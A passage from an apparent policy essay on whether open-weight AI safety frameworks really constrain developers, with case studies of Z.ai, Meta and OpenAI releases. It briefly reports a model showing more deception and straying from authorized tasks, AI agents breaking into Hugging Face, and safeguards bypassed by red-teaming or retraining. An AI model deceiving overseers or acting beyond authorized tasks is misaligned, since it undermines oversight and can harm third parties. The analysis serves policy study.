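Modular training is meant to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model. The developer could remove that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted users, such as vaccine researchers. Amodei lists recent work on this by AE Studio and Anthropic among methods that "may" make open models safer. To work, modular training would have to keep the dangerous knowledge from leaking into the rest of the model and prevent attackers from cheaply rebuilding what the developer removed.

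Neither method yet gives a developer a reliable way to pass a strict threshold. If one did, open-weight developers could meet a safety standard without monitoring anyone, and the entrenchment argument would be much weaker. A strict threshold would give them a stronger commercial reason to pay for this research than a light framework that lets them publish anyway.

### A trade between closed companies and the public

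Leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbor that would protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security threats. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate security cooperation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

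The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbor that would give closed companies legal room to cooperate against the theft and copying of their models. In return, companies that use it would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those versions had passed independent risk evaluations. The open versions would compete with the companies' closed models.

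This plan is a counterexample to the idea that strict evaluation must favor closed companies, because the same agreement would require both evaluation and openness. One weakness is that a company that dislikes the terms can decline the safe harbor. A company could also satisfy a loose definition of "capable" with an old model that nobody wants. The plan doesn't support light frameworks, because it would require an independent evaluation before each release, which is more than Meta or Nvidia promises.

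### From a company's promise to everyone's law

Most of this dispute is about laws, but the charge is about voluntary frameworks. Meta and Nvidia are both large companies, and each one's framework binds only itself. If Meta adopted a much stricter threshold, DeepSeek and a three-person startup would have the same duties as before.

Meta could lose business if it withheld a model's weights, which may be a good commercial reason for it to prefer a light framework. This possible loss doesn't show that a heavier framework would protect closed companies in general. Some customers would go to closed rivals, but others would choose another open model, and Meta could still offer its own model through its own service.

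The entrenchment argument therefore holds only if voluntary promises become industry standards and then law. This has partly happened. METR proposed frameworks in 2023, companies promised them at Seoul in 2024, and California made them compulsory for large developers in 2025. Anthropic's June proposal would do the same nationally.

SB 1047 offered the clearest way for one company's strict safety framework to affect another's legal duty. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered whether the developer's safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with comparably powerful models. A strict framework at Meta could therefore have made a court more likely to find that a rival with a light one had not taken reasonable care. But the comparison was only one of several factors, it applied only to models above the $100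 million threshold, and the bill failed.

Under SB 53, Meta can be penalized for breaking its own promises, but those promises don't raise the standard for other companies. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less. This helps explain why a framework might be light, but it also supports the charge that the company is avoiding constraint, since it is avoiding promises it might have to keep.

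American lawmakers also became more careful about small developers as they turned frameworks into law. California raised its revenue cutoff from $100 million in the draft to $500 million, and New York copied the higher figure. So far, the US evidence counts against the prediction that strict promises by large companies will eventually burden small ones. The EU's threshold makes the prediction more plausible in Europe.

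The claim that heavier requirements protect closed companies is more convincing for duties that open-weight developers cannot meet. Closed companies' frameworks rely heavily on monitoring users and blocking accounts. If lawmakers treat those measures as the normal way to make a model safe, even a careful open-weight developer may be unable to comply. Light frameworks offer little protection against that outcome because they give lawmakers no alternative standard to copy. An open-weight developer could offer one by committing to retraining tests, staged release and a stated limit above which it would keep the weights private.

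## What developers did when a model looked dangerous

A framework that constrains its developer should sometimes make it do something it would rather not, such as delay a release or keep a model private. Few open-weight developers have publicly done either for safety reasons. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests. OpenAI published the weights the next month, after concluding that even a version trained to be dangerous stayed below the "High" threshold of its framework. The framework gave OpenAI a specific threshold to test against, although the result allowed the release.

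The two main cases since then are Z.ai and Meta. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 without a published framework. Meta, which has a framework, moved its models from open to closed and then partly back.

### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, once it had finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. The company had trained the model to find software flaws, but wrote in the model card that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had not aimed for such a large improvement in building exploits.

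According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it used one system to screen risky requests and another to monitor the model's work, and further trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai said it also reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Of these measures, only the training is part of the weights, and retraining can undo it. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement on X that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the published model.

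Three days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai went ahead and announced the release of the weights on August 28, two weeks after unveiling the model, though noze dates the files to August 25. Li Zixuan, a Z.ai executive, said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's hacking ability, according to 凤凰网.

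Safety may explain only part of the two-week delay. The South China Morning Post reported that Z.ai had also planned to offer GLM-5.2 to subscribers before publishing its weights. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*, concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the company accomplished in that time. Later tests suggest that the safeguards remained weak, since Anthropic got past them in most attempts and the model refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. The delay may have helped defenders more. Z.ai started a program to audit selected open-source projects, but two weeks is little time to find serious flaws, fix them and get users to install the fixes.

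Z.ai also changed the license. It had published GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, modify and sell a model. The GLM-5.3 license is nearly the same, but it adds a condition for companies that sell access to the model as a service and, with their affiliates, take in more than $10 billion in any twelve months. noze reports that such a company must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use, and that Z.ai decides what the review involves. The condition would cover hosts the size of Microsoft or Amazon. It could improve safety, because these hosts could offer the model to many customers. But it exempts small hosts, which may monitor their customers less carefully, and it gives Z.ai some commercial leverage over the largest ones. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has the ordinary MIT license.

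No published framework appears to have required the delay. Z.ai promised a framework at Seoul, but the Future of Life Institute had found none by June, and Z.ai cited the model's abilities as its reason for the delay. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that this seemed to be the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. He took it as a sign that Chinese developers were managing the risks of open weights with more sophistication. Wagner may have been sympathetic to Z.ai, since Concordia AI later wrote its framework for open weights with Z.ai staff, but a single earlier case would be enough to disprove the claim that this delay was the first of its kind.

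Z.ai delayed the release, but there is no sign that it had decided what result would keep the weights private, and it named an approximate release date before it had finished the assessment. If a written rule had required GLM-5.3's safeguards to withstand retraining, Z.ai would probably still be withholding the weights.

Z.ai's safety and commercial motives for delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights are hard to separate. Calling a model too dangerous to publish immediately also advertises it, and Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted Mythos models. Until the weights came out, people who wanted GLM-5.3 had to use Z.ai's service. But the delay also put Z.ai at a disadvantage, because developers could already download Kimi K3.

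The Chinese government may also have considered whether these models were too dangerous to release. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not consider GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. If officials had asked Z.ai to delay its release by two more weeks, the public would probably not know.

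### Meta's Muse models

Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, the same month it released version 2 of its framework, and kept the model's weights private. Fortune (2026) noted that anyone could download Meta's earlier models, while few people would be able to use this one outside Meta's own products.

In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that the model had probably reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. It considered the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, its own assistant. To publish the weights, Meta would have needed safeguards that work on other people's computers. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* has a similar result for a related model, and its final rating also applies to a chat service that Meta runs. By July, Meta also could not rule out high cybersecurity risk from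 Muse Spark 1.1.

| Model | Weights | Risk before safeguards | Risk after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Closed | Probably high for chemical and biological weapons | Acceptable within Meta AI |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | Closed | High not ruled out for chemical and biological weapons | Moderate or lower within Meta AI |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | High not ruled out for chemical and biological weapons or for cybersecurity | Moderate or lower |
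| Muse Glimmer | Open | Moderate or lower | No reduction required |

On August 10 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a powerful personal computer. It was Meta's first open-weight release since Llama 4, sixteen months earlier, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). In the model card, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces, Meta says the framework did not strictly apply because Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark and therefore not "Frontier AI".

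Meta inferred that Glimmer's risk was moderate or lower for cybersecurity and loss of control, because Muse Spark, a stronger model, had received those ratings. Muse Spark had probably reached the high rating for chemical and biological weapons, so Meta could not make the same inference there and ran tests instead. Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on all six tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory skill, including 37% against 48% on a virology test. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to "materially enable new threats". In addition to this marginal-risk argument, Meta tested Glimmer on the obstacles that would otherwise stop or limit real attackers, and again rated the risk moderate or lower.

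Glimmer is weak evidence about whether the framework constrains Meta, because a much stricter framework would probably have allowed this release too.

### The release of Muse Spark 1.2

Muse Spark 1.2 is a harder test. Meta launched it as a closed model in early August and promised five days later to publish the weights (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). It released them on October 15 under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the same model.

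Meta had been unable to rule out high risk from the previous version in two fields. Read literally, the framework allowed Meta to publish version 1.2 only with safeguards that survive retraining, unless the new version was less dangerous. On the day of the release, PyTorch announced that its software supported further training of the model. Such support is normal for an open model, but it also makes it easier to remove safeguards by retraining.

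Meta could have complied in two ways. Better tests, or changes to the model before its weights were released, might have justified a moderate rating even without safeguards. Or Meta might have found safeguards that meet this condition, which would be an important technical advance. Either finding would belong in the full evaluation report, which Meta had not yet published when it released the weights. In version 2, Meta says that some changes, such as a move from closed to open release, call for a prompt update to a preparedness report, but it does not require the update before the release.

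A defender might say that Muse Spark Open added little to what people could already download. In August, Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' general index of ability, slightly below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which both scored 60. But version 2 defines its dangerous outcomes by what people could do without general-purpose AI, so a similar model from Z.ai should not by itself lower Meta's rating.

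Meta's own test results also need outside checks. Fortune reported that the company admitted using specialized, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores. In a danger test, a company benefits from a low score, which it can get by trying less hard to draw out the model's abilities.

### Commercial reasons for Meta's choices

Meta's releases also fit a commercial pattern in which the company publishes weights only when it has a stronger closed model. Muse Spark 1.2 was still closed when Meta published Glimmer. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 three days after launching Muse Wonder, which it says is more capable, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026).

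A safety rule would often produce the same pattern, because a company's strongest model is usually also its most dangerous. The timing in August favors the commercial explanation. The framework had not changed since April, yet five days after launching Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model, Meta promised to release its weights. Meta had probably planned the announcement in advance, although a reassuring test result could have arrived in those five days. The announcement came with Glimmer, a long essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and a set of policy requests to Washington.

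Zuckerberg gave competitive reasons in the essay, writing that American open models should be "the best globally" and calling for the removal of hurdles that make it harder for them to compete (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Patience interprets the strategy as a way to distribute Meta's AI on hardware that Meta does not control. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) emphasizes Zuckerberg's effort to distinguish Meta from OpenAI and Anthropic.

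So commercial strategy probably explains why Meta decided to open Muse Spark 1.2. The framework may still have affected what Meta did to the model before publishing it. Ars Technica reported in August that Meta would release the weights in the next few weeks, but Meta took more than nine weeks. Safety tests could explain the wait, and so could the work of getting the 816-billion-parameter model to run on Apple's desktop computers, a capability Meta featured prominently in its announcement.

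Patience also reports that Meta announced a new governance structure for model releases, with an independent board. If the board can stop a release, it would provide the outside check that both versions of the framework lack. A blocked release would be better evidence that Meta is constrained than anything in its public record so far.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI, a closed company, planned a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, for October 2026 but shelved it after safety tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

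This went further than Z.ai's delay, because OpenAI shelved the model itself, but it is unclear whether the published framework was responsible. Jain referred to company standards, which may include internal rules outside the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also had reason to be careful because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and a model that strays from its authorized tasks could cause a similar incident. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. If so, the requirements constrain the company, whether or not they come from its framework.

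The Future of Life Institute had found earlier in the year that OpenAI was among the companies that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. A company can therefore act more strictly even as it loosens its published promises. This helps the defenders of light frameworks somewhat, since it suggests that companies with loose frameworks don't always make careless decisions, but it also makes a framework's text a poor guide to what the company will do next time.

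OpenAI had less to lose by stopping than a company whose strategy depends on open releases, because it could keep selling access to its existing models. It also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Closed companies can also limit who uses a model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary hold with the lasting registration requirements that Anthropic and OpenAI impose for their models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

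Closed companies with more detailed frameworks therefore have a somewhat better public record of holding models back. This does not show that heavier frameworks work better, because these companies often build the most capable models and so encounter dangerous ones sooner. A fair test would compare what companies did with equally dangerous models. Meta found that high risk was possible with Muse Spark 1.1, added safeguards and kept the weights private, much as a company with a heavier framework might have done. The difference between frameworks would be easier to see if two companies wanted to publish equally dangerous weights and only one had a strict rule against it, but there is no clear case of this yet.

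### Thresholds that have not stopped a release

There is no public sign that either version of Meta's framework has stopped Meta from publishing weights it wanted to publish. A critic can conclude that the framework's threshold is too high or too vague ever to stop a release. A defender can reply that Meta has not yet wanted to publish a model dangerous enough to reach it.

Suppose an observer thinks a company's framework is equally likely to be binding or empty, and the company then releases five models and withholds none. How much this record counts against the framework depends on how close the models came to a properly set threshold.

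| Chance that each model reaches a proper threshold | Chance that a binding framework allows all five | Observer's new estimate that the framework is binding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9⁵, or 59% | 37% |
| 50% | 0.5⁵, or 3% | 3% |

The observer should change their mind only a little after seeing five fairly harmless models, but should be nearly certain after seeing five worrying ones. Llama 4, which Meta published two months after version 1.1 of its framework, was probably closer to the harmless case. The Muse Spark models are closer to the worrying one, because Meta could not rule out high risk from several of them. But Meta kept most of those models closed, so only the release of Muse Spark 1.2 tests the rule for open weights.

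Webster's inference about Beijing has a similar weakness. Officials who allowed Kimi K3's release may have judged its risk acceptable, or they may have had no procedure for judging it.

A company can show that a threshold no model has reached is a real limit by publishing how far each model fell short of it. OpenAI did this in part for gpt-oss. Over successive reports, readers could see whether models were getting closer to the limit, so that it might soon matter, and whether the company was raising it as they approached.

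Meta could also apply its thresholds to models it did not build. In version 2, Meta commits to evaluating comparable models, including externally available ones, and to publishing the results in its preparedness reports. In those reports, it could also state the risk level it would assign GLM-5.3 if it were about to release that model itself. A high rating would make it hard for Meta to release an equally dangerous model later. If the rating were moderate, critics could reasonably ask what a model would have to do to be rated high.

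Decisions inside companies are harder to study. Meta's framework may have led it to cancel a dangerous open release before anyone outside the company heard of it. Another company might cancel a disappointing model and give safety as the reason. An outside auditor could help distinguish these cases if the company gave it a dated release plan before testing began. The auditor could later compare the plan with the test results, the risk rating and what the company did.

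The best evidence that a framework constrains a company would be a case in which the company followed it against its commercial interest. For example, a company might announce an open release, find that the model exceeded its written threshold, and keep the weights private while a competitor published a similar model. Publishing a model rated high-risk, with safeguards that a few hours of retraining could remove, would be equally strong evidence that the framework did not constrain the company.
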